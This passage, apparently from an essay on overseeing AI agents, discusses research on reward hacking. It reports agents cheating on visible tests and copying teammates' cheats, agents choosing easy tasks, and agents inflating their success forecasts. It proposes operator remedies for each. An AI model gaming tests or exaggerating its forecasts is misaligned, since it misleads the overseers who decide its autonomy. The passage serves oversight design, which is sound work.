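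Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments with more than 20,000 agents that could see a shared record of their teammates' work. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was anything to copy. After seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was labeled as rejected. Operators who find a false success should therefore remove it from any record that other agents can read, instead of leaving it there with a warning.

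Choosing easy tasks is harder to deal with, because a good agent should also decline tasks it would probably fail. If an agent takes only routine tasks and succeeds on 90% of them, that result is honest, but it doesn't show that the agent is ready for unfamiliar code. To find out, the operators have to assign some tasks themselves, as they would in random trials of an agent that has stopped acting, and ask for a forecast on every task, including those the agent would otherwise decline.

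The last remedy is to keep the score for forecasts separate from decisions about the agent's freedom. Developers can train the agent with a proper scoring rule and a reward for correct work, as Damani and colleagues did. Operators can decide how much freedom to give it by comparing audited results with their risk target. They can also correct any bias in the forecasts without adding a penalty to the agent's training.

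This separation can't be complete, because the forecast still determines whether the agent acts on each task. If training also rewards the agent for every task it finishes but doesn't penalize errors, the agent will earn more reward by forecasting higher, and it may raise its forecasts again after each correction. Operators can keep correcting a uniform exaggeration, but once the agent forecasts 1 on everything, its forecasts no longer distinguish between tasks, and no correction can restore that information. Training therefore has to penalize errors and escalations at the same rates that the operators used to set the threshold.
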